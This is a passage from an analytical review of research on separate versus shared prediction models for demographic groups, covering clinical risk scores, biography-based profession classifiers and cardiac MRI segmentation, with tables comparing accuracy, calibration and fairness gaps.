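The smallest dataset is used to predict heart disease, and another is the sleep apnea data. Two are used to predict deaths among patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot supply enough blood to the vital organs. One comes from eICU, a database of intensive care units across the United States, and the other from MIMIC, which covers a single hospital. The last two are used to predict deaths in intensive care more generally, one with data from MIMIC and the other with data from 137 medical centers in 12 countries (SAPS). The SAPS groups combine HIV status and age, and all the others combine age and sex.

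The researchers compared a group-blind model with three other designs. The first was a coupled model with an adjustment for each attribute, so the adjustment for old women was the sum of the adjustments for women and for old people. The second was a coupled model with a separate adjustment for each combination of attributes. The third was fully decoupled. The researchers trained the models on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

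Before training, the researchers corrected differences between groups in how common the outcome was. Otherwise a group could appear to gain from its own model only because its base rate was unusual. But matching each group's average risk is one of the main ways a separate model can improve calibration, so this step removed some of the possible benefit.

These are the results for separate logistic regressions compared with the group-blind one. All changes are in percentage points, and positive numbers are improvements.

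| Dataset | People | Groups | People per group | Error | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | 6 | 192 | +7.0 | +5.3 | −1.1 |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU | 1,341 | 4 | 335 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −4.1 |
| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC | 5,289 | 4 | 1,322 | +2.2 | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Heart disease | 181 | 4 | 45 | +2.6 | −6.0 | −6.3 |
| Intensive care deaths, MIMIC | 25,366 | 6 | 4,228 | +3.2 | +3.3 | −0.3 |
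| Intensive care deaths, SAPS | 7,797 | 4 | 1,949 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Calibration worsened most on the three datasets with fewer than 400 people per group, where ECE rose by 1.1 to 6.3 points, compared with at most 0.6 points on the others.

The heart disease result is especially uncertain. Its reported error rates are all multiples of 1/76, which suggests a test set of 76 people. The improvement of 2.6 points would then amount to two patients.

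The coupled designs hardly affected accuracy. Their error was at most 0.3 points lower and at most 1.3 points higher than the group-blind model's. The gains from decoupling therefore came mostly from weighting the features differently for each group, rather than from raising or lowering a group's overall predicted risk.

Separate models can also use different features. In an example from the paper, a model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. With test 1, it makes 20 mistakes among the 60 people in group A and 5 among the 75 in group B. With test 2, it makes 10 mistakes in A and 20 in B. A developer who must use one test for everybody picks test 1, which gives 25 mistakes in total instead of 30. Group A then gains nothing over the group-blind model, which also makes 20 mistakes there. Separate models could use test 2 for A and test 1 for B, and make only 15 mistakes in total.

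### How both can happen

Overfitting, which is worst when a model has little data, tends to make predictions too extreme. That raises ECE but changes error only if a prediction crosses the decision threshold.

In the earlier example of 300 men and 100 women, one feature has opposite meanings for the two sexes. The true risks are 80% or 20%, but the shared model predicts 65% or 35% and gets the direction wrong for women. Separate models could get the direction right for both sexes but overfit and predict 90% or 10%.

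| Model | Error | ECE, everybody | ECE, men | ECE, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 35% | 0 | 15 points | 45 points |
| Separate, fitted perfectly | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate, overfitted | 20% | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |

The overfitted separate models have an error 15 points lower than the shared model's and an overall ECE 10 points higher. But calibration improves within each group, by 5 points for men and 35 for women. The shared model has an overall ECE of zero only because its mistakes about men and women cancel out.

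A rise in overall ECE therefore doesn't prove that calibration got worse for every group. On five of the six datasets, ECE fell for at least one group. On the sixth, eICU, it rose for every group, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

Statisticians measure overconfidence with the calibration slope, the factor by which a model's log-odds must be multiplied to fit the outcomes. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The log-odds are 2.20 for a risk of 90% and 1.39 for a risk of 80%, so the overfitted models in the example have a slope of 1.39/2.20 = 0.63. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) calculates how many people a developer needs for an expected slope of 0.9, at which a true risk of 80% would become a prediction of about 82%. It also considers how likely a model is to be acceptably calibrated, because a sample that is large enough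 on average can still produce a bad model. In a decoupled system, this can happen to each group's model.

### The spread inside the averages

The changes for individual groups were much larger than the averages. This table gives the best and worst changes among groups with their own logistic regression.

| Dataset | Error, best group | Error, worst group | ECE, best group | ECE, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
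| Sleep apnea | +21.7 | −7.8 | +1.7 | −6.6 |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU | +13.0 | −8.6 | −0.9 | −6.2 |
| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC | +7.9 | 0.0 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| Heart disease | +10.6 | −8.4 | +10.1 | −4.6 |
| Intensive care deaths, MIMIC | +20.8 | −0.6 | +11.2 | −2.5 |
| Intensive care deaths, SAPS | +3.5 | −23.3 | +9.4 | −19.1 |

On the SAPS data, separate models slightly reduced overall error but raised one group's error by 23.3 points. That group was small, so it barely affected the average.

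The paper's table does not show which group was worst affected. The text gives a rise of only 10%, for HIV-positive patients over 30. Several other figures in the text also differ from those in the tables. The tables are more reliable because they contain the full results.

The tables count groups with statistically significant gains and violations, but the counts do not fit the other results. On the MIMIC intensive care data, for example, separate models raised AUC for all six groups, by 1.1 to 11.4 points, yet the table lists violations for all of them. The sizes of the changes are therefore more informative than the counts.

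### Deaths among patients with kidney injury

In a separate study, the researchers predicted deaths among 2,066 critically ill patients receiving continuous dialysis for kidney failure. About half of the patients died. The researchers divided the patients into six groups by sex and three racial categories.

The next table compares the coupled logistic regression, which adjusted for sex and race, and the separate ones with the group-blind model.

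| Group | Group-blind error | Gain from coupled model | Gain from separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 59.0% | +3.5 | +33.1 |
| White women | 23.9% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Other women | 27.0% | +6.6 | +9.1 |
| Black men | 26.7% | −2.7 | +15.6 |
| White men | 30.0% | +8.1 | +3.7 |
| Other men | 23.4% | −1.9 | +1.3 |

The coupled model reduced overall error by 1.4 points but made predictions worse for Black men and for men in the "other" category. Men in the "other" category would have had 5.6 points less error if they had reported a different race. A hospital that added race to its model and checked only the average error would have missed both problems.

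For Black women, a separate model reduced error from 59% to about 26%, a gain of about 33 points, although the paper's text gives 37.3. Part of the reason is that the group-blind model did worse than chance for them, both in its error rate and in ranking their risks (its AUC was 43%). The paper's table does not give the number of Black women. A test set of one fifth of the 2,066 patients would have 413 people, or 69 per group on average, and a small group's error rate could change a lot with different test patients. The result shows how poorly a shared model can perform for a minority, but 33 points may not be a reliable estimate of what another hospital would gain.

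Here, Black women's calibration error (ECE) fell by 11.9 points with their own model, and no group's ECE rose. But the results were quite different with other kinds of model.

With random forests, which average many decision trees, separate training reduced error for all six groups, by 3.1 to 17.8 points. It also worsened calibration for all six, by 1.7 to 8.1 points. With small neural networks, separate training increased error for every group, by 1.6 to 16.3 points. So results from the same patients and groups can be evidence for or against separate models, depending on how the developer trains them.

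### Giving each group the best available model

A hospital could train a group-blind model, a coupled model and separate models, then use whichever works best for each group, as Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest. If the choice were based on error, white men would get the coupled model, white women could get either the coupled or a separate one, and the other four groups would get separate models. No group would have a higher error than with the group-blind model, at least on the data used to choose the models.

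A simpler version uses the group-blind model for the groups that the coupled model harms and keeps the coupled model for the rest. On the kidney data, this would remove the losses for Black men and other men but give up the much larger gains from separate models.

The best model also depends on the measure. White men had the lowest error with the coupled model, but their AUC improved by 10.4 points with a separate model and by only 0.6 with the coupled one. A hospital that uses the scores to decide whom to treat first might therefore prefer the separate model. It would need to check that scores from different models are comparable, because a ranking of all patients would mix them.

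If a hospital uses the same patients to choose the best of several models and to report that model's error, the reported error also tends to be too low. Suppose three models each have a true error of 25% for a group, and the hospital tests them on 50 patients from that group. Chance alone typically moves each measured error by about six percentage points. If the three measurements were independent, the lowest would on average be about five points too low. Models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, which reduces this effect, but the hospital should still confirm its choice on new patients.

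Sometimes none of the group-specific models helps. In that case, the researchers recommend that a clinic not ask patients about group membership, particularly if the information is sensitive, like HIV status, or requires a medical test.

### A larger comparison favors shared training

The evidence from larger hospital databases is much less favorable to separate models. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared separate and shared models on five tasks. Three tasks used records from 212,140 Stanford patients to predict deaths in hospital, stays of at least a week and readmission within 30 days. The other two predicted deaths in intensive care, one among 21,139 MIMIC patients and the other among 30,680 eICU patients.

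They grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time. They tried training a separate model for each group, sampling every group equally during training, choosing the model that did best for the worst-off group, and using several training methods that give more weight to whichever group is doing worst. With few exceptions, ordinary training on all patients' data worked best overall and for each group.

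The exceptions mostly concerned calibration. In the Stanford data, only 0.69% of patients aged 18 to 30 died in hospital, compared with about 2% of all patients. The shared model's predictions for this age group were off by an average of 0.63 percentage points, nearly as much as the death rate. Separate training reduced this error by 0.30 points. It also improved calibration for patients aged 30 to 45, and equal sampling improved it for Black patients. Suriyakumar and colleagues had corrected differences in base rates before training, so their separate models had less opportunity to improve calibration in this way.

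Even a very large database can provide little data for training a separate model. The Stanford data include 8,189 Black patients, about 2% of whom died. That is about 160 deaths, roughly 100 of which would be in the training data.

The two studies disagree most clearly about deaths in intensive care, because both used MIMIC and the same rules for selecting patients. Separate models improved accuracy on average in one study, while shared training was best for every group in the other. Several differences could explain this:

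- The shared models of Pfohl and colleagues took sex and age as inputs, so they were not group-blind.
- Those models were neural networks with at least 128 units per layer, which can learn that a blood test means something different in old and young patients. The networks in the other study had layers of five and two units.
- Suriyakumar and colleagues split patients by age and sex together, which may have revealed patterns that a split by one attribute hides.
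- They list 25,366 records for this task in one table and 21,139 patients in another. If they duplicated some records to rebalance the data, and copies of the same patient ended up in both the training and test sets, overfitted models would look better than they really are.

The size of the shared model is probably an important part of the explanation, since flexible models often gain less from splitting. Pfohl and colleagues say that separate training might help more with simpler models, smaller datasets or very unequal groups. For a hospital that already has a flexible shared model, they recommend collecting more data from the groups it serves badly, or finding more informative features.

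### Separate models for men and women with aneurysms

A more recent study is closer to the conditions in which separate models might help. *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Kerr, Sen and colleagues, 2025) used data on 378 men and 159 women with this dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Women get these aneurysms less often, but theirs are three to four times as likely to rupture. The models predicted whether an aneurysm would remain stable or would either rupture or need repair.

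The researchers trained a general model and a separate model for each sex, using five different splits of the data. Their abstract compares each model's highest AUC across the five splits. This favors models whose results vary a lot, so the averages are a fairer comparison.

| Patients and model | Average AUC | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Women, general model | 80.2% | 85.6% |
| Women, own model | 86.8% | 81.9% |
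| Men, general model | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| Men, own model | 82.2% | 72.8% |

Ranking improved for both sexes, but women's accuracy fell by almost four points. Each test included only about 31 women, of whom about seven had unstable aneurysms, so misclassifying one more woman lowers accuracy by about three points. Calling every woman's aneurysm stable would have been right 77% of the time. These data justify investigating separate models further but not adopting them yet.

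Kerr and colleagues also trained a shared model on equal numbers of men and women with aneurysms of similar diameter. This improved predictions for women without making them worse for men. If that result holds in larger samples, a hospital could get some of the benefit of separate models for women without maintaining two models.

### Repairing the probabilities

Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. A common method is Platt scaling, which takes the score $s$ from a trained model and fits a second logistic regression to it:

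$$\text{corrected risk}=\sigma(a+bs)$$

The developer estimates $a$ and $b$ on patients not used to train the model. With log-odds as the score, $a=0$ and $b=0.63$ would correct the overfitted predictions of 90% and 10% in the example to the true risks of 80% and 20%. As long as $b$ is positive, the order of patients within the group stays the same, so the group's AUC does not change. The correction requires only two numbers per group, compared with dozens for the model itself. But it also requires separate data from every group, and a small group may have too few patients to set some aside.

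Suriyakumar and colleagues applied Platt scaling to their neural networks but do not report applying it to the other models. The table shows how overall ECE changes when separate models replace a group-blind model of the same kind.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forests | Neural networks with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | −1.1 | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Cardiogenic shock, eICU | −4.1 | −1.9 | +1.5 |
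| Cardiogenic shock, MIMIC | −0.6 | −2.3 | +1.0 |
| Heart disease | −6.3 | +1.1 | −4.5 |
| Intensive care deaths, MIMIC | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Intensive care deaths, SAPS | −0.3 | +0.3 | +13.9 |

With recalibrated networks, separate training improved ECE on five datasets instead of none. The improvement on one of these, the SAPS data, is weak evidence. The group-blind network had an AUC of only 19% there, so something had gone badly wrong in training and almost any model would have done better.

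The other results suggest that recalibration can prevent much of the loss, but this evidence is indirect. The networks differ from the logistic regressions in more than their calibration, and the paper does not compare the same networks with and without Platt scaling. Recalibration also can't make a model accurate if it has learned little. On the apnea data, the separate networks had slightly better ECE than the group-blind one, but their error was 8.1 points higher.

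A shared model with bad calibration does not always need a separate correction for each group. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* tested a shared model on young Dutch adults with psychotic disorders. The full version underestimated risk by a similar amount in both sexes. With its average error, a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of about 28% for men and 26% for women. One correction for everybody would fix most of this underestimation. The estimates for women were also less certain, so a separate correction for them could have added more noise than it removed.

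### How much harm a test could miss

The kidney study shows what the limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived for such tests means in practice.

The proof considers one situation in which personalization makes no difference to any group and another in which it makes a difference to a single group, chosen at random. These are hard to distinguish because the auditor doesn't know which group to check, and with more groups, chance is more likely to produce the same pattern in at least one of them.

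Suppose the auditor wants to confirm that each of the six groups gains at least five points of accuracy, and has 413 test patients divided equally, or 68 complete sets of six. With $m=68$ and $d=6$, the formula gives

$$1-\frac{(1+4\times0.05^2)^{34}}{\sqrt6}=1-\frac{1.40}{2.45}=0.43.$$

The limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove applies to the sum of the probability that the test approves a harmful model and the probability that it rejects a beneficial one. Deciding by coin toss gives a sum of 100%. The main paper defines the probability of error as the average of the two, which would halve the figures. Its limit of three yes-or-no attributes for 50,000 people is therefore the point where the sum, not the average, passes 50%.

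| Gain to confirm for every group | Sum of error probabilities, 413 patients | Sum of error probabilities, 2,066 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | at least 59% | at least 56% |
| 3 points | at least 54% | at least 24% |
| 5 points | at least 43% | no limit from the formula |
| 10 points | no limit from the formula | no limit from the formula |

Using all the patients for testing would make gains of three or five points easier to detect, but would hardly help with a gain of one point. It would also leave nobody to train the models on. The paper's rule of thumb, that each group should contain more people than there are groups, is therefore only a minimum. The kidney data easily satisfy it, with six groups and 344 people per group, but in the worst case that is still too few people for a reliable test of a one-point gain.

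The worst case is also unlike most real comparisons, because the proof assumes that the personalized and group-blind models give different answers for every patient. If they disagree about only 20% of patients, the random variation in the difference between them falls by more than half, and a test needs about a fifth as many people for the same precision.

Unequal group sizes make the problem harder. The example assumed 68 test patients in every group, but if only 15 were Black women, a test could easily miss harm to them, no matter how many white men it included. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* extends the limits to groups of unequal size and to outcomes other than yes or no.

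Large harms are easier to detect. In a simulation with COMPAS data, a coupled model reduced accuracy by nine points for Asian men, the most harmed of nine groups. The test was wrong more than half the time with fewer than 20 people per group, but became much more reliable with larger samples. A hospital with a few hundred patients can therefore hope to detect a loss as large as the 23 points in the SAPS data, if enough of those patients belong to the affected group. It has little chance of ruling out a loss of one or two points.

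## Predicting professions from online biographies

The clinical studies often had too few patients in a group to show whether separate models help. Text datasets can be much larger, so a shortage of data is less likely to hide a benefit. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, trained separate classifiers for men and women on a large collection of online biographies and got almost the same results as with a shared classifier.

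### The biographies and the gap

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 professions, of which the largest is professor (118,400) and the smallest is rapper (1,406), and half are no longer than about 72 words. The researchers removed each biography's first sentence, which names the profession, and the task is to predict the profession from the rest. They inferred gender from "he" or "she", so the data include only two genders. Researchers still use the collection, for example in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025).

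The true positive rate for a profession is the share of its members whom the classifier correctly assigns to it. The gap for profession $p$ is the difference between the men's and women's rates, and the root mean square (RMS) summarizes the gaps over all 28 professions:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_p=\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men},p}-\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women},p},\qquad \mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{28}\sum_p \mathrm{Gap}_p^{\,2}}$$

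Suppose a classifier recognizes 70% of male surgeons and 50% of female surgeons, but 50% of male nurses and 70% of female nurses. The gaps are +20 and −20 points, so their average is zero, but their root mean square (RMS) is 20. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight. Gaps of 0 and 20 have the same average as two gaps of 10, but their RMS is about 14 instead of 10.

These gaps matter if an employer uses the classifier to find candidates. When names and pronouns were left in the biographies, one of De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those the classifier identified, so they would be underrepresented among the people reached by an advertisement that relied on it.

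### Four methods compared

Zhu and colleagues used logistic regression, ran each experiment five times and averaged the results. They compared separate classifiers with three other ways of reducing bias:

- Equality of opportunity adjusts the classifier to bring men's and women's true positive rates together.
- Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the biographies with gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she".
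- Iterative nullspace projection turns each text into numbers and repeatedly removes the part that reveals gender.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap | Women's true positive rate | Men's true positive rate | Professions where the gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared classifier | 79.89% | 15.65 | 80.58% | 78.70% | – |
| Separate classifiers | 79.87% | 15.61 | 80.57% | 78.67% | 39% |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.81% | 11.98 | 73.35% | 71.41% | 39% |
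| Data augmentation | 79.79% | 14.15 | 80.56% | 78.51% | 39% |
| Nullspace projection | 78.14% | 12.11 | 78.90% | 76.77% | 14% |

Separate classifiers changed none of the overall figures by more than 0.04 points. The RMS gap fell very slightly, but without rappers it would have risen slightly. The rate for female rappers rose from 68.5% to 73.0%, which is probably only one or two more women in the test set, and it varied by more than three points between runs.

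Equality of opportunity reduced the gap by 3.67 points, but accuracy fell by 7.08 points and both genders' true positive rates fell by more than seven points. In some professions the gap became much wider. For psychologists it grew from 3 points to 25, because the men's rate rose while the women's fell from 65% to 48%.

Equal rates are possible without this. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) used the same biographies and adjusted each gender's decision thresholds after training. With BERT, a neural language model, they report a gap of zero at 85% accuracy, the same accuracy as their separate BERT classifiers.

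Data augmentation seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, since it reduced the gap by 1.5 points and accuracy by only 0.1. The result for nullspace projection is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues used BERT to process the text only for this method, so some of the difference from the shared classifier may come from BERT. The method's rates for individual professions also often varied by five points or more between runs.

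### The "do no harm" test

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for each profession to guard against levelling down. The gender with the lower true positive rate must not do worse, and the gap between the genders must shrink. A stricter version also requires that the other gender not do worse.

Counting from the paper's results for the 28 professions gives the following:

| Method | Gap shrank | Gap shrank and worse-served gender did no worse | Gap shrank and neither gender did worse |
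|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Equality of opportunity | 17 | 8 | 0 |
| Data augmentation | 17 | 14 | 4 |
| Nullspace projection | 24 | 12 | 6 |

No method passed in more than half of the professions, and the methods failed for different reasons. Nullspace projection narrowed most gaps, but in half of those cases the rate for the worse-served gender also fell. Separate classifiers seldom lowered that rate when they narrowed a gap. Their main problem was that they widened 11 gaps.

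The separate classifiers' results on this test are within the range of chance. If both genders' rates moved up and down at random by similar amounts, on average the gap would shrink in 14 professions, about 10 or 11 would pass the basic test, and three or four would pass the strict one. With the separate classifiers, 13 professions passed the basic test and six passed the strict one.

The paper requires a substantial reduction in the gap but counts any reduction as a pass. Models, the profession with the widest gap, passed when their gap fell from 38.70 to 38.68 points. Among the 13 professions that passed with separate classifiers, the gap shrank by more than one point only for rappers and yoga teachers.

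Zhu and colleagues conclude that decoupling did best on their test, most clearly when they weight professions by the number of people in them. Professors strongly influence that result because they made up 30% of a random sample of 30,000 test biographies in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026). With decoupling, the gap for professors fell from 0.20 to 0.19 points, so the whole profession counted as a success. Data augmentation also raised the rates of both male and female professors, but the gap grew to 0.25 points, so the whole profession counted as a failure. Since no method's weighted score exceeded 50%, professors must account for well over half of decoupling's score. A method can therefore come first on this test while doing almost nothing, and Zhu and colleagues recommend the test only as an entry requirement.

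### Why so little changed

One explanation, which is an inference, not a finding of the paper, is that words indicate a profession in much the same way for both genders. For example, "anesthesia" suggests a medical job whether the biography is a man's or a woman's. If so, separate classifiers could learn little that a shared one had missed.

This fits the theory that the benefit of splitting depends on how much outcomes differ between groups for people with the same features, and on how much the groups' features overlap. The biographies seem to overlap a lot. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and pronouns, took equal numbers of men and women from each profession and trained classifiers to guess gender. The classifiers were right only 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A shared classifier would therefore have had trouble applying different rules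 to men and women, so separate ones should have done better if different rules were needed.

But even if words mean the same for both genders, separate classifiers can behave differently, because men and women are unevenly spread across professions. Suppose 200 biographies could equally well describe a surgeon or another kind of physician:

| | Surgeons | Other physicians | Prediction of the gender's own classifier |
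|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 40 | Surgeon |
| Women | 20 | 80 | Other physician |

Decoupling can raise accuracy while widening the gap between men and women. A shared classifier would label all 200 people "other physician", which is correct for 120 of them. Separate classifiers reduce the error from 40% to 30%, but they identify every male surgeon and no female surgeons, so the gap for surgeons grows from 0 to 100 percentage points.

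*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) tested a shared network with an added component for each gender. Accuracy on the biographies rose from 82.3% to 82.4%, but the RMS gap widened from 16.0 to 19.2 points.

It is a little surprising that Zhu and colleagues found neither effect. The true positive rate for female surgeons was 36.12% with the shared classifier and 36.13% with the separate ones. Perhaps few biographies were ambiguous enough for separate classifiers to make a difference, or the shared classifier had already picked up gender from other words. The paper describes its separate classifiers only briefly, and their setup may also have kept them nearly identical to the shared one.

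A second experiment by Han and colleagues gives better evidence for the inference. They weighted the training data so that men and women counted equally within each profession, which removes the effect in the surgeon example. They did the same for African American English and Standard American English in a task that classified tweets as positive or negative.

| Data | Accuracy, reweighting only | Accuracy with group components added | Gap, reweighting only | Gap with group components added |
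|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, by gender | 79.4% | 79.4% | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| Tweets, by dialect | 74.0% | 74.9% | 21.5 | 13.8 |

The components for each group made almost no difference for biographies but helped with the tweets, where the groups' language differs more. Without reweighting, however, they lowered accuracy on the tweets from 71.6% to 64.8% and more than doubled the gap, from 31.0 to 65.2 points. This is probably because positive and negative tweets were unevenly divided between the dialects in the training data, and the components learned that imbalance.

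### How to test the explanation

A direct test would be to train one classifier on men's biographies and one on women's, with equal numbers of each from every profession, and evaluate both on each gender. If words signal professions in the same way for men and women, the men's classifier should do about as well on women's biographies as the women's classifier does. Repeating the test with two random halves of the data would show how large a difference chance alone produces. Training a shared classifier on only as many biographies as each separate one would show how much accuracy the separate classifiers lose by having less data.

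Researchers can also compare the weights that the classifiers give to each word, as Cheng and colleagues did for strongly gendered words in six professions. Words such as "wife" and "husband" counted for more in the shared classifier, while "girls" and "sister" counted for more in the separate ones. The classifiers therefore differed, but this comparison gives little evidence about ordinary professional words.

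The same study shows that separate training does not remove gender norms from the predictions. In professions with mostly men, the classifier trained only on women still tended to give higher scores to women whose biographies read more like men's. People who use neither "he" nor "she" have no classifier of their own. Cheng and colleagues found only 21 such biographies of professors, and even fewer for every other profession, so they tried both the men's and the women's classifiers on these biographies.

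### Newer language models

Adapting a language model to a demographic group can improve its performance for reasons other than the information about the group. Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2022), in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, further trained a language model on customer reviews from five countries and trained it to predict the writer's gender. Its average F1 score on sentiment, which combines precision and recall, rose from 67.0 to at most 68.6. But extra training on the same reviews without gender information raised the score to 68.0, so most of the gain came from training on reviews.

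To detect hate speech, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, trained a separate copy of a language model for each gender or racial group in the data, then merged the changes into one model. Accuracy was similar to that of a model trained on all groups together. Fairness improved for five of seven gender groups and three of eight racial groups. Some groups were small, with as few as 59 comments. Because everyone gets the merged model, the experiment doesn't show whether each group would have been better off with its own copy.

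Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, ran a test closer to the one the biographies need. They predicted how individual people would label comments for hate speech, and compared models given those people's real demographic details with models given shuffled ones. In the most favorable of four setups, real details raised AUC from 64.7% to 66.0%, while shuffled ones lowered it slightly. In the other three, real details changed it by at most 0.2 points.

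They also built an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the text model's prediction mainly when that model is uncertain. It raised AUC by 0.2 to 4.2 points across two datasets and two text models. The task is to predict each person's own judgment of whether a comment is hateful, and people disagree, so the same comment can have different correct answers. Demographic details are therefore more informative here than in the biographies, where a person's profession does not depend on who reads the text.

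## Separate networks for heart scans

Cardiologists judge how well a heart pumps by outlining its chambers on MRI scans, and neural networks can now do this automatically. Collections of scans often contain far more people from one racial group than from the others, and a shared network can then be much less accurate for the small groups. *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2021) compared three remedies: a separate network for each of six racial groups, and two methods that use a single network. Separate networks raised the scores of all five minority groups, but training one network on equal numbers of scans from every group raised them further.

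### Scoring an outline

The scans came from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 British volunteers. For 5,903 of them, experts had outlined the blood in the left ventricle, the muscle around it and the blood in the right ventricle. The researchers used 4,723 people's scans for training, 590 for tuning and 590 for testing.

The usual measure of an outline is the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas:

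$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|X\cap Y|}{|X|+|Y|}$$

Suppose the expert's outline $X$ covers 100 pixels, the network's outline $Y$ covers 110, and 90 pixels are in both. The Dice score is 180/210, or 86%. The same error lowers the score more for a small shape. Moving a square outline sideways by one pixel lowers the score to 95% if the square is 20 pixels wide, and to 90% if it is 10 pixels wide.

Differences in these scores can affect a diagnosis. Doctors classify heart failure partly by ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, tested a shared network on 150 people with diseased heart muscle. Using its outlines to judge whether the ejection fraction was at least 50% led to the wrong result for 8 of 107 White people (7%) and 10 of 43 others (23%).

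### Separate networks against balanced batches

All the designs in the 2021 study used nnU-Net, a segmentation program that adjusts its own settings to the data. The researchers built the separate networks by first training one network on everybody for 500 epochs (rounds of training). They then made a copy for each group and trained it for another 500 epochs on that group's scans alone. This is a form of transfer learning, since even the smallest group's network benefits from earlier training on thousands of other scans.

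The second method, balanced batches, put equal numbers of scans from each group into every small batch that the network learned from. The third method added another network that learned to recognize race from the scan and its outline. The two networks trained separately for 500 epochs and together for 500 more.

The table gives average Dice scores on the test scans. The group sizes come from the 2022 study, which used nearly the same people but left out those with heart disease and some other illnesses.

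| Group | Scans for training and tuning | Shared network | Separate networks | Balanced batches | Joint race recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,570 | 93.5% | about 91% | about 91% | about 93% |
| Asian | 313 | 88.9% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 90.6% |
| Black | 190 | 85.9% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 89.6% |
| Other | 144 | 85.7% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 88.3% |
| Mixed | 136 | 84.5% | 93.2% | 93.8% | 88.0% |
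| Chinese | 87 | 83.8% | 93.0% | 94.4% | 88.2% |

(The 2021 paper also gives 87.6% for Chinese people under the shared network, but 83.8% is the figure that matches its scores for the separate parts of the heart.)

Separate networks raised the minority groups' scores by four to nine points but lowered the score of the White group, the largest, by about 2.5 points, so they failed the rationality condition for that group. The unweighted average over the six groups rose from 87% to 93%, but the average weighted by group size fell from about 92.2% to 91.4%.

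The loss for White people is odd because a shortage of data cannot explain it. Their scans made up about 80% of the shared network's training data, and their own network trained for another 500 epochs on thousands of scans from White people alone. Part of the drop may be chance in training, since the paper reports only one split of the data. The gains for the minority groups are larger but were measured on few people. About 2% of the people were Chinese, which would be around 12 of the 590 in the test.

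Puyol-Antón and colleagues nevertheless rank separate networks first of the three methods, because they judge fairness by how much the groups' scores differ. One of their measures divides the highest error of any group by the lowest, where error is 100% minus the Dice score. This ratio was 2.38 for the shared network, 1.62 with balanced batches and 1.35 with separate networks. Yet balanced batches gave all five minority groups higher scores than separate networks did, and gave White people about the same score. The ratio is higher with balanced batches than with separate networks only because the minority groups moved further ahead of the White group.

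Another comparison shows the measure's weakness. The researchers trained a network on just 87 people from each group, 522 in all. It had the best ratio of any design, 1.09, but scored about 80% for everybody.

### How much the shared start matters

The separate networks may have worked because they built on shared initial training. The small balanced network, trained only on its 522 scans, reached 80%, while the Chinese group's network reached 93% with the shared training and at most 87 scans of its own.

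Separate networks did much worse in a study that doesn't describe a shared start. *Fair AI-powered orthopedic image segmentation* (Siddiqui, Littlefield and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to outline bones in 766 hip and 707 knee X-rays. With separate networks by race, hip scores fell from 92.7% to 91.1% for White patients and from 92.0% to 90.8% for Black patients. With separate networks by age, the hip score for patients aged 50 or younger fell much further, from 92.1% to 81.7%. That group had about 77 hip images for training, close to the number of Chinese participants in the heart study. The two studies also used different networks and body parts, so the shared start is only the most likely explanation for the difference in results.

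Neither study shows whether a group does better with its own network than with another group's. Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues (2025) make that comparison for brain scans in *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation*. They trained each network on about 30 people from one of four groups (Black women, Black men, White women or White men) and tested it on all four. The task was to outline the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain. One type of network and an older method without deep learning were more accurate for people of the race they had trained on. nnU-Net, the program used in the heart study, did well whether or not it was tested on the group it had trained on.

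This matters for hospitals that do not record race. Balanced batches and joint race recognition require patients' race only during training, but separate networks require it for every new patient so that the right network can be chosen. A hospital could use a computer to predict race from the scan, but the recognition network in the heart study was right only 77% of the time on average. Wrong predictions hardly matter where using the wrong network does no harm, as with nnU-Net on the brain scans, but in that case there is also little reason to have separate networks.

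### Where the gap came from

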